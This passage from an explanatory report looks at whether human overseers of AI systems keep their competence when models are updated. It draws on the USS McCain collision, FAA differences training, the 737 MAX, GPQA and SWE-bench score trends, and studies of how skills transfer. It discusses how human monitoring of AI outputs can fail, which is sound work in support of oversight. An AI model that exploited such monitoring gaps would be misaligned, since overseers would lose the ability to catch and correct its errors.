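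The safety board blamed poor training, but also the design of the touch screen, written procedures that did not explain how to transfer control, tired sailors and weak supervision by the Navy. We can't tell from this collision how much better a trained crew would have done, and the sailors were steering a ship, not checking an AI system. But an oversight team can also discover during a failure that it no longer knows how to take over. *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (The Maritime Executive, 2019) reports that the board recommended that helmsmen demonstrate proficiency in every function of the system, including transfers of control. Overseers could likewise demonstrate that they can halt a new version and hand a case to a colleague before the organisation starts to rely on that version.

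### How pilots move between aircraft variants

Aviation has a standard way to decide how much pilots need to relearn when they change aircraft. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) gives guidance on comparing a "candidate" aircraft with a "base" aircraft that pilots already fly. A board uses the comparison to recommend minimum training, checks and recent experience. Pilots get credit for what the two aircraft have in common, and any shortened check has to cover all the differences that matter.

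The training has five levels, from A to E. At level A, pilots can learn the differences by reading about them. Level B adds teaching, such as a computer course, while levels C and D require practice on training devices. At level E, the aircraft differ so much that pilots need much the same training as for a new type. The board can test whether level A or B is enough by having pilots who know only the base aircraft fly the candidate. An organisation could copy this test by giving its overseers a batch of the new model's outputs containing known errors before deciding on a training course.

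This approach fails if nobody tells pilots about an important difference. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had accepted a short computer course for pilots coming from the previous 737. Neither the course nor the manuals explained MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

Even the developer of an AI model may not know all the important differences between a new version and the old one. A team can look for them by running both versions on past cases whose correct answers it knows. The cases that only the new version gets wrong are good training material. But if the new version fails once in 100 cases, the team will find only about 20 errors in a library of 2,000 cases, which will leave many weaknesses undiscovered.

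### The argument from the speed of AI progress

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article published in July 2026 as its author's own view, argues that better training for each new version may not help if the systems improve faster than people can learn. It repeats Bainbridge's point about lost practice and adds that each improvement means overseers need to know more to find the remaining mistakes. People had a generation to adapt to the calculator, but AI systems can overtake their overseers within months.

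The article supports the claim about speed with two tests. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score rose from under 5% in 2023 to well over 90% on a version checked by people. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of that version's problems, so the rise in programming skill may be smaller than it looks.

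The GPQA scores point to a serious problem. If an expert and the leading model make mistakes independently, then in 100 questions the expert would be right and the model wrong on about four, while the model would be right and the expert wrong on about 33. An expert who replaced the model's answer at every disagreement would make about eight right answers wrong for each wrong answer corrected.

But overseers can look up a source, run the code or ask a colleague instead of answering every question from memory, and they can reject an answer without having a better one. Exam scores also don't measure how well people detect errors. The article gives no data on overseers of successive models to support its claim that many could no longer do the job unaided.

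Even if overseers get worse at catching errors, fewer may get through if the new model makes fewer. If 1 in 100 outputs is flawed and overseers catch 70% of the flaws, they miss 30 in every 10,000 outputs. If a new model makes half as many errors and overseers catch only 50% of them, they miss 25. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm those 25 do, because errors that survive several rounds of development may be the hardest to notice.

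The argument is strongest for knowledge of a particular model's faults, which can go out of date as soon as the model changes. It is weaker for knowledge of medicine or accounting, which changes far more slowly than AI does. Overseers may lose this knowledge if they stop using it, but a new model doesn't make it false.

### What carries over

Of the AI studies, the one of 36 programmers who checked a coding agent's work comes closest to testing whether competence carries over. Because the agent was new to all of them, the results weakly suggest that domain expertise carries over to a new tool better than experience with other tools does. But the researchers didn't change the agent during the experiment, so they couldn't measure how much competence the programmers would lose after a change.

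Good checking habits should carry over because they don't depend on where a model fails. An accountant who always compares an AI's total with the bank statement will catch a wrong total from any model. The studies of X-ray screening gave mixed results on whether such skills carry over to unfamiliar objects. These studies are only a partial test because they changed the objects people were looking for, not the machine.

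Bad habits carry over just as easily. Developers who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests will probably assume the same of the next agent's code. Overseers may also trust a new model as much as the old one before they have evidence that it is as reliable. For the first few weeks after an update, an employer could have overseers check a random sample of the outputs they would normally let through, and tell them what they missed.

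The study of 16 cardiac surgery departments provides some evidence for team routines such as speaking up and reviewing early cases together. Those teams were learning an unfamiliar technology, so the study is closer to a model change than most teamwork research. But it did not measure missed errors, and the new operation also disrupted routines that had worked well before.

A team's routines are therefore most likely to survive an update that leaves everyone's job the same. If the old system flagged suspicious scans for a radiologist and the new one writes the whole report, the team has to decide again who checks what and who can stop the system. On the McCain, a reassignment of duties in a busy shipping lane led to the transfer that nobody noticed. An oversight team could agree on its new roles and rehearse them on past cases before the new system handles real ones.
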